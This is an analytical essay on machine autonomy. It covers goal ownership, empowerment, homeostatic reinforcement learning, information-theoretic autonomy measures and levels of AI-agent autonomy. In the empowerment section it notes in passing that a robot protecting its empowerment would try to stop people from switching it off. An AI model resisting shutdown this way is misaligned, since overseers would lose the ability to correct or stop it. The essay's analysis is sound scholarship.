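A goal can be an agent's own even if pursuing it benefits only others. Nothing has taken over the honeybee that dies after stinging, and a nurse who exhausts herself for her patients does not have borrowed goals because other people benefit. By contrast, a fungus that infects certain ants makes them climb a plant and clamp their jaws onto it before they die, which helps the fungus spread its spores. The climb does nothing for the ant, and it is natural to say that the ant has lost control of itself. Its case seems different because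 a foreign organism is interfering with how the ant normally steers itself. Who benefits is evidence of such interference, but it isn't what makes the goal foreign.

Haselager's position is a compromise between this counter-reply and the parity reply. He thinks a system can have goals of its own without having freely chosen them, if they matter to its success or failure. A robot's goals are its own when they arise from its body and controller continually trying, together, to maintain *homeostasis*, which means keeping certain internal quantities within limits. A robot that regulates its energy level is to some extent pursuing a goal of its own, even though it is not free to ignore that goal. He also thinks designers can increase a robot's autonomy by letting artificial evolution shape its behaviour, and ideally its body and controller together.

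This view seems right to reject the assumption behind the designer objection. But a flat battery matters mainly to whoever wants the robot to work. To exclude such cases, Haselager's condition would have to require that the robot's body depend on its actions in more than one respect.

### Machines that generate some of their goals

Researchers have tried several ways of letting machines set their own goals. In 1995, the computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno formalised this idea. They defined an *agent* as anything with a goal, so even a cup could count while someone is using it to hold tea. An *autonomous* agent also has *motivations*, which are standing desires or preferences that lead it to generate and adopt goals.

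A courier robot might have one motivation to keep its battery charged and another to keep its corridors clear. If the battery runs low at noon while a box is blocking a doorway, the robot might decide to move the box first and then recharge, although nobody has told it to do either. The robot generates these goals and their timing, but the designer still chooses the motivations, their strength and how they turn into goals.

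More recently, researchers have built agents that invent their own tasks. Colas and colleagues (2022) surveyed this research and called such agents *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". An autotelic agent needs a way to represent possible goals and check whether it has achieved them. It sets itself a goal, practises and uses the results to decide what to try next. One common rule is to practise whatever it is improving at fastest.

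Suppose a robot arm has tried three tasks. Its success rate rose from 20% to 35% at stacking blocks and from 90% to 91% at pushing them, and stayed at 0% at lifting the table. The rule selects the task with the largest gain, so the arm practises stacking rather than pushing, which it has nearly mastered, or lifting, which it can't do at all. If stacking later becomes routine, the arm will switch to another task. Nobody planned that order, but the designer chose the rule that rewards improvement and the range of goals that the arm can represent. Some of these agents widen that range by combining words into descriptions of goals that nobody has given them, although the words still come from people.

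### Keeping options open

*Empowerment* replaces a list of motivations with one quantity. It measures how much influence an agent could have on what it will sense next. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, define it for a state s as

E(s) = max I(S′; A)

where A is the agent's action and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I(S′; A) is the *mutual information* between them, which is the number of bits that the later sensor reading provides about which action the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways of distributing probability among the available actions. If every action has a certain outcome, this simplifies to

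E(s) = log₂(number of outcomes the agent can tell apart)

A robot in a corridor of five cells can step left, step right or stay put, and it can sense which cell it is in. If it steps into an end wall, it stays where it is. From the middle cell, it can be in any of three cells after one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. From either end, it can be in only two, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Empowerment can also be calculated over two moves.

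| Robot's position | One move ahead | Two moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| End cell | 1.00 bit | 1.58 bits |
| Next to an end cell | 1.58 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Middle cell | 1.58 bits | 2.32 bits |

A robot that maximises empowerment moves away from the ends of a corridor, although nobody has programmed it to avoid walls. It goes where its available actions could most affect what it senses, whether or not it ever takes them. Its empowerment falls to zero if someone locks it in a box or its sensor fails.

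Random movement does not raise empowerment. Suppose the robot can only step left or right, and a faulty motor randomly reverses one command in ten. Its empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If the motor reverses half the commands, the robot moves as much as before, but its empowerment is zero because its choices no longer affect where it goes.

Tom Froese and the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke criticise researchers in embodied AI for letting designers supply a robot's values from outside. In response, Guckelsberger and Salge propose empowerment as a value that comes from inside the agent. The agent can calculate it from the effects of its own actions, without a task or external reward. Empowerment also depends on the agent's body, so a robot with a broken wheel would value different places from an intact one.

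The table shows that the robot's preferences still depend on the designer's choices. The robot has no preference among the three inner cells when it looks one move ahead, but prefers the middle one when it looks two moves ahead. The designer has to decide how far ahead it looks, what counts as an action and what its sensors can distinguish. Most importantly, the designer chose to make the robot maximise empowerment. Another engineer could build the same robot to minimise empowerment, and it would then spend its time in corners.

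Guckelsberger and Salge make the stronger claim that a system achieves organisational closure, as a living cell does, if it keeps its empowerment above zero. They argue that an agent with zero empowerment has no influence over what it perceives, so it cannot obtain what it needs to stay organised. A switched-off robot has zero empowerment even with a full battery, so a robot that protected its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off.

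The claim goes too far, because the corridor robot keeps at least 1 bit of empowerment without making or repairing any part of itself. Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximising empowerment does not give an agent a precarious existence, which has to come from how the agent depends on its environment. Empowerment could help a system whose existence is already precarious, but for any other system it is an unusually general goal that someone else chose.

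### Rewards that depend on the body

Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which comes closest to Haselager's idea. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer or experimenter decides how much reward each outcome gives. Here, the reward depends on what the outcome does to the agent's internal state. With a single internal quantity h, such as stored energy, and an ideal level h*, the simplest measure of the agent's *drive* is its distance from the ideal:

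D(h) = |h* − h|

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the ideal level is 10 and a pellet adds 3 units. If the agent is at 6, the pellet takes it to 9. The drive falls from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3. If the agent is at 9, the same pellet takes it to 12. The drive rises from 1 to 2, so the reward is −1, even though no one has changed a setting.

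The full version handles several quantities at once, such as energy, water and temperature. Keramati and Gutkin also proved that, when an agent discounts the future, maximising reward is equivalent to minimising its deviations from the ideal over time. Pursuing reward and staying healthy are therefore the same task, at least for the quantities in the model.

The agent generates the value of each pellet from its own condition, unlike the warehouse robot, whose points are fixed. But the ideal level, the list of quantities and the formula for drive are still set from outside. Evolution largely set their counterparts in a rat, so the parity reply applies here as well. However, a rat without energy dies, while a simulated agent does so only if a programmer has added a rule that ends the run.

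### Weak and strong autonomy

In all these designs, the machine chooses particular goals by a standard that someone else chose. Some writers describe this by distinguishing two levels of autonomy. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025), which credits the distinction to earlier work, defines *weak autonomy* as the ability to choose actions by one's own judgement in pursuit of goals that come from outside, and *strong autonomy* as the ability to set one's own goals and values and revise them when necessary.

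Yamada's paper presents a theoretical design, without an experiment, that assigns each level the functions it would need. The lowest level has perception, memory, and the ability to describe a situation and to move. Yamada calls a system with only these functions reactive, although it is not reactive in the sense used here because it has memory. Adding a function that evaluates what the system perceives and remembers gives weak autonomy. Strong autonomy requires a further function that can rebuild all the others, including the evaluation function.

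By these definitions, Shakey was weakly autonomous at best, since people typed in its goals. The courier robot and the autotelic arm are harder to place because they set themselves goals but can't revise the motivations or rule behind them. Yamada treats autonomy as a spectrum, which leaves room for them in between.

Yamada also sympathises with the view that all intelligent behaviour could arise from maximising a single well-designed value function. This view is hard to reconcile with strong autonomy. If everything a machine does serves one function, so does any change it makes to its goals. The machine might drop chess for mathematics, but only because mathematics scored higher on that function. Someone else designed the function, so by Yamada's definition the machine's autonomy would be weak.

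The problem is not peculiar to machines with a single function. To revise a value for a reason, an agent needs some standard by which the new value is better. Let V(t) stand for all the agent's standards at time t and x(t) for what it experiences. Each revision then has the form

V(t+1) = g(V(t), x(t))

where g is the agent's way of revising. It cannot have chosen V(0), since before it had any standards it had nothing to choose by. It did not choose its first way of revising either. The philosopher Galen Strawson has used a regress of this kind to argue that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do. If strong autonomy means choosing all of one's standards, people lack it as surely as robots do.

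It might seem that an agent could escape its starting point gradually. Suppose its standards are numbers, and each experience replaces a tenth of what was there before:

V(t+1) = 0.9V(t) + 0.1x(t)

After 50 experiences, the starting values contribute only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent, of the result, so the designer has almost no influence left. The other 99.5% comes from what happened to the agent, which means its surroundings now determine what it values. One kind of heteronomy has replaced the other, much as it did when engineers freed robots from a plan by leaving more of their behaviour to the environment.

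Strong autonomy can reasonably mean that an agent can question any one of its goals in light of the others, and that its own standards help determine which experiences change it. It cannot require the agent to have chosen or outgrown those standards. For example, the mercenary's discomfort at killing helped change him. Another soldier could have seen the same deaths and felt nothing, so the war alone does not explain why he changed. He didn't choose his capacity for discomfort, but it gave him a way to judge the values his father had taught him.

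If all of a machine's revisions serve one fixed reward, it has no other standard for judging that reward. People usually have several standards that can conflict, so someone may come to reject obedience out of pity, or a faith out of curiosity. An engineer could also give a machine several standards and let it revise each in light of the others, but would then have much less control over the goals it ended up with.

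## Measuring autonomy with information theory

A machine that can revise its standards in light of one another seems to govern itself more than a thermostat does, but it is hard to say how much more. Boden held that autonomy comes in degrees but gave no way to measure them. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues proposed a measure, which they called tentative, in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (*BioSystems*, 2008). Roughly, a system scores well if its present state helps to determine its next state and the environment alone is not enough to determine it.

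### Uncertainty in bits

The *entropy* of something that varies is how uncertain we are about it before we look. If its possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

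Mutual information, the quantity behind empowerment, is the amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. *Conditional* mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third thing:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Here H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z, and H(X | Y, Z) is what remains for someone who knows both Y and Z.

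The thermostat turns the heat on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Suppose a window is open, so the weather sets the room's temperature and the heater has no effect on it. A quarter of the readings are below 19, a quarter are above 21 and half are in between, in random order. A reading below 19 or above 21 determines the switch's next position. In between, the switch stays where it was, which is equally likely to be on or off, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. Averaged over all readings, the remaining uncertainty is half a bit. Knowing the switch's present position as well removes that uncertainty, so the present position contributes half a bit of information that the temperature does not.

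This half bit is the thermostat's score on the first measure that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed. If S is the system's present state, S′ its next state and E the state of the environment, then

A₀ = I(S′; S | E)

The simplest thermostat scores 0 because the temperature alone determines what the switch does. Every reactive system also scores 0, even one that acts at random with probabilities set by its input, because its previous state never helps to predict its next state.

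The second measure leaves the environment out:

A* = I(S′; S)

Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A₀ when the system cannot influence its environment, and A* when it fully controls its environment. For example, a switch might stay where someone first set it, while a lamp always follows the switch. If we treat the lamp as the environment, A₀ is 0 because the lamp's state already reveals the switch's position, even though the switch alone determines its own later positions and controls the lamp. If the switch is equally likely to start on or off, A* is 1 bit.

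Most organisms fit neither description, because they influence their surroundings and their surroundings influence them.

### Some very small machines

The two measures are easier to compare in machines with one bit of state. Suppose first that the environment is also a single bit, set by a coin toss at every step.

A *copier* sets its state to the environment's bit. The environment completely determines the copier's next state, so A₀ is 0. The copier's present state is a copy of the previous toss, which is independent of the next one, so A* is also 0.

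A *latch* starts with a random bit and keeps it. The environment contains no information about that bit, and the latch's present state specifies it exactly, so both measures are 1.

A *flipper* changes its state when the environment's bit is 1 and keeps its state when the bit is 0. Someone who knows the bit can predict the next state from the present one, so A₀ is 1. To someone who doesn't know the bit, the flipper is as likely to change as to stay the same, so A* is 0.

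If the copier's environment alternates between 0 and 1, it still determines everything the copier does, so A₀ remains 0. But a copier in state 0 will always be in state 1 next, so A* is 1. This is why A* is unsuitable for a system driven by its environment.

The last machine is a register with two cells that store the two most recent inputs from a random environment. When a new input arrives, the previous one moves to the second cell. The register's next state therefore contains the current input, which the environment supplies, and the previous input, which only the register still holds. The bit from the previous input gives the register an A₀ of 1.

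| Machine | Environment | A₀ | A* | Flow from environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Latch | random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flipper | random | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copier | alternating | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-cell register | random | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column, I(S′; E | S), is the information that the environment adds about the next state once the present state is known. A system is *informationally closed* when this flow is zero. The latch is trivially closed because its surroundings don't affect it. The copier in the alternating environment is closed even though its state carries information about its surroundings. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) defines *non-trivial informational closure* as A* − A₀, which is 1 for this copier.

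The regularity behind the copier's high score is all in the environment, and if the alternation stopped, the copier would follow the new sequence just as closely. Some researchers interpret a high score as a sign that a system models its environment and so needs less information from it, but that interpretation is too generous here.

Neither the flipper's state nor the environment's bit alone gives any information about what the flipper will do next, but together they predict it completely. Information theorists call this *synergy*. More generally, *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) points out that accounting for a third variable can make two others appear either more or less dependent on each other. Bertschinger and colleagues consider synergy a problem for their measure because the result can't be attributed to the system or the environment alone.

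### Watching a system and intervening in it

Even without synergy, observation may not show whether the system controls the environment or the environment controls the system. Suppose an observer watches the switch and the lamp on many days, and on each day both stay on or both stay off. The records would be the same whether the lamp follows the switch or the switch follows the lamp, with A* equal to 1 and A₀ equal to 0.

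The observer can move the switch by hand to find out whether it controls the lamp or follows it. The switch moves back if it follows the lamp and otherwise stays in its new position.

For cases like this, Bertschinger and colleagues defined a causal form of their measure, which requires knowing how the parts interact. As Albantakis (2021) explains in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, causal measures use the probabilities that result from setting the system's state, instead of those that occur when it runs undisturbed. The causal form of A* is 1 for a switch that leads and 0 for a switch that follows. It also corrects the copier's score in the alternating environment from 1 to 0, since setting the copier's state does not change what it copies next.

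The flipper's score remains ambiguous even when an experimenter sets its state directly. The state determines what happens next if the experimenter holds the environment's bit fixed, but setting the state has no predictable effect if the bit keeps varying at random.

### Forecasting a system from its own past

Estimating these probabilities takes a lot of data, especially when a system has many possible states. The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed a more practical measure based on *Granger causality*, a statistical method in which one variable counts as a cause of another if its past improves forecasts of the other. *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (Seth, 2007) defines a system's *G-autonomy* as the extent to which its own past improves forecasts of its future, compared with forecasts from the past of external variables alone. Seth (2010) developed the measure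 further in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*.

In practice, a researcher fits two linear equations to the data and compares the variance of their errors:

G-autonomy = ln(error variance without the system's past ÷ error variance with it)

For example, suppose a quantity x keeps four-fifths of its value at each step and gains some random noise with a variance of 1, while nothing outside affects it:

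x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + noise

Without x's past, the best forecast is its long-run average, and the error variance is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8. With x's past, the only error left is the noise, which has variance 1. The G-autonomy is ln 2.8, or about 1. If x did not depend on its past, both forecasts would have the same error variance and the G-autonomy would be 0.

Seth applied the measure to a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation could increase G-autonomy. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) later argued for reformulating the measure as part of their work on Granger causality between groups of variables.

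G-autonomy is proportional to A₀ with a longer record of the environment when the variables follow a bell curve. Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that Granger causality is equivalent to a form of conditional mutual information for such variables, and the same algebra gives the result for G-autonomy. For other systems, the linear equations can fail to capture how a system's past affects its future. The flipper's G-autonomy would be 0 while its A₀ is 1, because the effect of its state reverses whenever the environment's bit changes, so its past would not improve a linear forecast.

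### Ninety-seven agents that could follow a path

Albantakis tested many of these measures on simulated agents whose wiring she could inspect completely. Each agent had to follow a path across a grid, where symbols indicated when to turn left or right. It earned points for each location it visited on the path and lost a quarter of a point for each step off the path. Its brain was a network of sensors, motors and at most four hidden units between them. Evolution determined which units were connected and what rule each unit followed.

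She set three tasks. In the fixed-symbol task, 0 always meant left and 1 always meant right. In the two-symbol memory task, the meanings were assigned at random for each trial, so an agent had to discover and remember what each symbol meant. The four-symbol memory task was similar but had four possible symbols. She ran evolution 50 times for each task and took one agent from the last generation of each run. All 50 agents from the fixed-symbol task completed every path, but only 31 from the two-symbol task and 16 from the four-symbol task did. These 97 agents also completed two paths they had not evolved on.

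Two kinds of network evolved in every task. In one, signals between different units travelled only from the sensors towards the motors. In the other, hidden units also sent signals back to one another. Every agent had at least one hidden unit that fed back to itself, which is enough to store one bit of information from one moment to the next.

Albantakis calculated a version of A₀ that took account of the last four sensor readings. It was close to 0 bits for agents in the fixed-symbol task and about 1 bit for agents in the two memory tasks. In the two-symbol task, the extra bit was probably the agent's record of which symbol meant right. More symbols did not produce a higher score. But none of the successful agents in the four-symbol task used both of the sensors needed to tell all four symbols apart, and two of them used neither sensor.

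Within each task, the score hardly varied, even between agents with very different wiring, so it seems to have measured what the task required more than how an agent did it. A* did differ between networks, and was highest in some whose hidden units fed back to one another. But because the agents behaved deterministically, A* correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the entropy of their states, so it largely reflected how many different states an agent passed through and how evenly it divided its time among them.

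The causal form of the first measure varied much more within each task. It correlated with the observational form at 0.70, so a researcher who only watched the agents would often have ranked them differently from one who intervened in their circuits.

Albantakis also calculated *integrated information* (Φ), which comes from a theory of consciousness and measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another as a whole. Φ depends on how much dividing the system changes the way its present state constrains its past and future states, for the division that changes this least. If some division changes nothing, Φ is 0. In her agents, Φ was automatically 0 unless at least two hidden units could affect each other.

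Φ is a natural candidate for measuring autonomy if an autonomous system must be a unified whole. Aguilera and Di Paolo, who hold this view, investigated Φ in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018). They observe that autonomy is hard to quantify because an autonomous system must make itself distinct from its environment while continuing to interact with it.

But Φ can be 0 for an agent that depends on its own memory. One agent in the two-symbol task completed every path, but its Φ was 0 because only two units in its network fed back, each to itself. The agents in this task nevertheless carried about 1 bit of information that their recent inputs did not explain. An agent with two hidden units that fed back to each other could also have completed every path, and its Φ would have been above 0.

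Another causal measure was the share of the direct causes of an agent's movements that were in its hidden units rather than its sensors. This seems closest to the ordinary question of whether an agent's actions come from within. The share varied widely within every task and was not correlated with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. One agent from the fixed-symbol task had a high share but a Φ of 0 and a low score on the causal form of A₀. Another had a low share but an intermediate score on that form of A₀.

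Albantakis concludes that autonomy depends on how a system does something, so two systems that behave identically can differ widely in how autonomous they are. This follows if causal measures are the right ones. Her results show that the measures can disagree, but choosing between them requires a prior view of what autonomy is. A researcher interested in behavioural autonomy could reasonably consider two agents equally autonomous if they respond identically in every situation, and treat any measure that scores them differently as flawed.

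### How the scores change as an agent learns

Her agents evolved over generations but did not learn. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, calculated A₀ and A* repeatedly while agents were training. They also divided the information that an agent's state and its environment together provide about its next state into four parts. Some of it is unique to the agent's state, some is unique to the environment, some is shared, so that either source would provide it, and some is synergistic and requires both. The two measures combine these parts differently:

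A₀ = unique to the agent + synergistic

A* = unique to the agent + shared

The latch's bit is unique to its state, the flipper's is synergistic, and the copier's bit in the alternating environment is shared. A researcher who doubts that the flipper governs itself can therefore measure autonomy by the unique part alone. Ingel and colleagues suspect that the unique part measures autonomy better than A₀ when the environment drives the agent, but they leave the question open.

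In their first experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares. It lost 1 point for each move and earned 10 points when it reached food in one of the corners, but the food could vanish before it arrived. The agent had no memory they could examine, so they defined its state as the set of corners it was heading for. They considered A* the more suitable measure because the agent's movements affected where food appeared next.

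The shared information increased with training because the agent's destination matched the location of the food more often. The autonomy measures rose for most of the training but fell towards the end, which Ingel and colleagues attribute to the restrictions of the best strategy. When food had only a 4% chance of vanishing at each step, the best strategy was always to go after it. An agent that did so had no unique information left, because its destination depended entirely on where the food was.

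It would be odd to say that this agent governed itself less because it had learned to reach its goal. A hungry animal that always goes straight to visible food is easy to predict from its surroundings, but its hunger still explains why it goes to the food rather than the nearest rock.

In the second experiment, an agent with a neural-network memory earned points for reproducing the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1. Each repetition was randomly either fully visible or fully hidden. Ingel and colleagues trained 30 agents at each of 11 probabilities of hiding the pattern, from 0 to 1. They used A₀ because the agent could not affect the pattern. A₀ made up a small part of the total information about the agent's next state when the pattern was hidden no more than half the time, and most of it when the pattern was hidden more often. Measured in bits, A₀ fell as its share rose, because the total fell faster.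 Anyone comparing two agents' autonomy would therefore have to decide whether to measure it in bits or as a share of the total.

They also disturbed the environment in two ways. In one, each visible symbol had a 20% chance of being replaced by the other symbol. Agents with more unique information in the original environment tended to do better under this disturbance, and the correlation was stronger when the pattern had been hidden more often. This is what we would expect if the agents relied on memory instead of the unreliable symbols. But the comparison included agents at every stage of training, so some of the correlation could be because memory and skill both improved with practice.

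In the other test, the pattern changed to 2, 2, 2. Most agents copied the new pattern perfectly when they could see it and went back to 2, 1, 1 when they could not. None of the measures had an interesting relation to how well the agents did. An agent that continues the old pattern when the new one is hidden is relying on its own state, which raises its A₀, but it resembles the rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit. A₀ does not distinguish between useful independence from the environment and a failure to keep up with it.

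### When every input is on record

The two-cell register scores 1 on A₀ because it remembers an input that has gone. Bertschinger and colleagues allow for this by taking more of the environment's history into account. Their general measure, Aₘ, is the information that the present state gives about the next one for someone who knows the environment's current state and its m previous states:

Aₘ = I(S′; S | E, and the m states of E before it)

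For the register, A₁ is 0 because the bit that seemed to be its own was the previous input, which an observer can get from a record of the inputs without looking inside the register. A robot that remembers a light in a corridor would also lose its bit of measured autonomy once the record went back far enough to include the light.

The choice of m can greatly change the score of a counter that records the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. After 100 tosses, the counter's A₀, which is the uncertainty about the total for someone who knows only the latest result, is about 4.4 bits. The uncertainty is about 3.9 bits for someone who knows the last 50 results and 0 for someone who knows all 100. Biehl and Kanai (2020) studied such a counter in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* because its totals can also represent what an ideal statistician believes about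 the coin. They showed that its non-trivial informational closure grows without limit as the tosses continue. However, the counter never becomes informationally closed, because each toss changes it as much as the first did.

If a system is deterministic and starts in a known state, a complete record of its inputs determines its present state, so its score must fall to 0, however sophisticated it is. Albantakis points out that with a large enough m, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system. The system must have stored this noise, because a random event that leaves no trace does not make the present state more informative about the next.

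For people, this would give the wrong ranking. If we had a complete record of everything that had happened to Vermeersch's schoolgirls, the one who checked the proof might score 0. The one who refused because of a random event in her brain could score higher, because the record would not predict her refusal.

Albantakis therefore thinks it may make sense to discount memory for particular purposes, but not altogether, because memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings. That seems right, but it leaves m without a natural value. Reporting how quickly the score falls as m increases would be more informative. The register's score falls to zero after one more input, while the counter's stays above zero until almost the whole record is known. Neither result shows whether the system used its memories or only stored them.

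### Where the system ends

All these calculations start by dividing system from environment, and a different division can change the result. If the system is only the register's second cell, the first cell belongs to its environment. The second cell copies the first, so its A₀ is 0, whereas the whole register scores 1. The copier in the alternating environment also scores 0, but if we count the alternating bit as part of the system, nothing outside drives the larger system and it scores 1. Redrawing the boundary to include more of what controls a system can therefore make it look more autonomous.

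Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledged that they had taken this "seemingly innocent" distinction for granted. It is hard to draw for one of their test cases, the *glider* in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally, leaving old cells behind and taking up new ones, so no fixed set of cells can be the system. They also applied their measure to the computer model of autopoiesis that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published in 1974, in which a simulated system produces its own boundary.

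Later researchers have tried to find the boundary instead of assuming it. Barnett and Seth (2021) describe a way to search data for large-scale variables that are *dynamically independent*, meaning that they behave like systems in their own right, with laws distinct from those of their many small parts. This helps to identify a plausible unit, but a unit can have perfectly regular dynamics of its own, as the alternating bit does, without controlling itself.

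*Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (2026) examines what self-determination requires. To call a cause internal, we need to know what is inside the system. The paper argues that causal relations alone cannot define that boundary, and adds constitutive relations, such as that between a whole and its parts. It proves that, under certain constraints on these relations, a system must contain internal causes. It does not address whether the system maintains itself, so a system could meet the paper's conditions without being alive.

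### Scores without goals

Neither A₀ nor A* refers to a goal. The hour hand of a wind-up clock in a drawer can be treated as having 12 positions, each of which leads to the next. Over a day, it spends the same time at each position, so both measures give the clock log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Albantakis's agents scored about 1 bit in the tasks that required memory. The clock scores higher because it has more positions and its surroundings don't affect it, although it wouldn't correct the time if it ran slow.

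MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness has the opposite limitation, since a thermostat scores as fully goal-directed even though someone else chose its setting. Using both measures would exclude the clock and the simplest thermostat but would not show whether a system's goals were its own.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) come closer to a system's own standard in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, which defines *semantic information* as the information about its environment that a system causally needs to keep existing. A bacterium's record of recent food concentrations would count if the cell would die sooner without it. A record of a chemical that made no difference to the cell's survival would not count, although it could raise the cell's A₀. The definition separates useful memories from useless ones, but because it ties usefulness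 to survival, the honeybee's sting is a problem for it, as it is for the argument from self-maintenance.

A more recent proposal looks at what an agent's actions do to its surroundings. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines *bi-predictability*, P, from an agent's present observation O, its action M and the outcome O′ that follows:

P = I(O, M; O′) ÷ [H(O) + H(M) + H(O′)]

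The numerator of P is the information that the observation and action together give about the outcome. It is the sum of I(O; O′), which measures how well the observation alone predicts the outcome, and I(M; O′ | O), which measures what the action adds. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to start on or off, and a robot decides at random whether to press a button. P is ⅓ if the button alone determines whether the lamp ends up on, and also if the lamp stays as it started whatever the robot does. The two terms must be reported separately to show that the robot controls the lamp only in the first case.

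Even then, the calculation does not depend on where the action came from. A toy car that a child steers by remote control would get the same score as one that steers itself if both made the same movements in response to the same observations, with the same results.

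## Working without supervision as a separate sense of autonomy

An engineer could tell those two toy cars apart by checking whether a child is holding a remote control. Roboticists and AI companies usually call a machine "autonomous" if it operates without supervision. Autonomy in this sense depends on how long the machine works without a person and over what range of tasks. Sifakis, for example, ties a system's degree of autonomy to the set of goals it can pursue, so a car that only keeps to its lane ranks below one that can also overtake and cross intersections. A car that can pursue more goals leaves less for a driver to do, but this doesn't show whose goals they are.

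### Autonomous from whom, and in what respect

Castelfranchi (1995) argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* that autonomy is a relation, so "X is autonomous" is incomplete and the full claim is "X is autonomous from Y with respect to Z." He restated the idea in a commentary for *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012). Y can be the physical environment, if X does more than respond automatically to stimuli, or another agent able to influence or exploit X. Z can be a skill, a resource, a belief, a permission or a goal. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) point out in *Founding Autonomy* that if X is not autonomous from Y with respect to Z, X depends on Y for Z. A robot with a solar panel may be autonomous from its owner with respect to power but depend on the sun for it.

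Castelfranchi also separates *executive* from *motivational* autonomy. Roughly, an agent has executive autonomy if it can choose how and when to carry out a task, and motivational autonomy if its own motives led it to take the task on.

| X | Y | Z | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely controlled Mars explorer | Operator on Earth | Where it drives | No |
| Shakey | Person at the teletype | The order of its actions | Yes |
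| Shakey | Person at the teletype | Its goal | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Its owner | Which way it turns | Yes |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Its manufacturer | The rule for turning | No |
| Prisoner | His guards | Where he sleeps | No |
| Prisoner | His guards | Whom he is loyal to | Yes |

Unsupervised operation is a narrow kind of autonomy. The system carries out a task independently of its user or operator, and engineers also specify for how long. Self-governance requires much more. The system must also be independent of its surroundings and its makers, and this independence must extend to the standards by which it acts.

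The relation specifies only what does *not* control X, so even a radium atom would be autonomous from everything with respect to when it decays. Castelfranchi excludes such cases by requiring an agent to be at least goal-oriented. His analysis therefore depends on an account of goals and can't replace one.

### Levels named after the user's role

Engineers have for decades graded how much control people have over machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment to SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

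Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. To illustrate the levels of autonomy, they imagine a user who asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | The user is | What the agent does with the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | Suggests search terms and summaries while the user plans and leads the research |
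| 2 | a collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then shares the work, which the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | a consultant | Leads the work and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | an approver | Works alone, stopping only for things like a password or a decision the user must confirm |
| 5 | an observer | Produces the whole report, while the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

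The model, its tools and the computer are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day in the background without supervision, while a much more capable one may have to ask before every step.

The names of such levels are easy to misread because they can describe either the user's role or the AI's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with one by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role. In their scale, a "consultant" is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, whereas in the scale above, the consultant is the user and the agent is in charge.

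Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation* to find an agent's level. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below some threshold, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then more help, until it passes. The least user involvement it needs to pass determines its level.

Under this procedure, an agent's level still depends on its capability. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 90% with advice. It is at level 5 if the threshold is 50%, level 4 if the threshold is 70% and level 3 if the threshold is 85%. A better model with the same interface would reach a higher level. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much its designers allow it to do alone. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, so the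 agent doesn't have to be run. But the code doesn't show how the agent and its user behave together.

### How long people leave an agent alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much autonomy people allow AI agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its programming agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Researchers timed each turn from when Claude began working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) made by customers' agents. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting it themselves.

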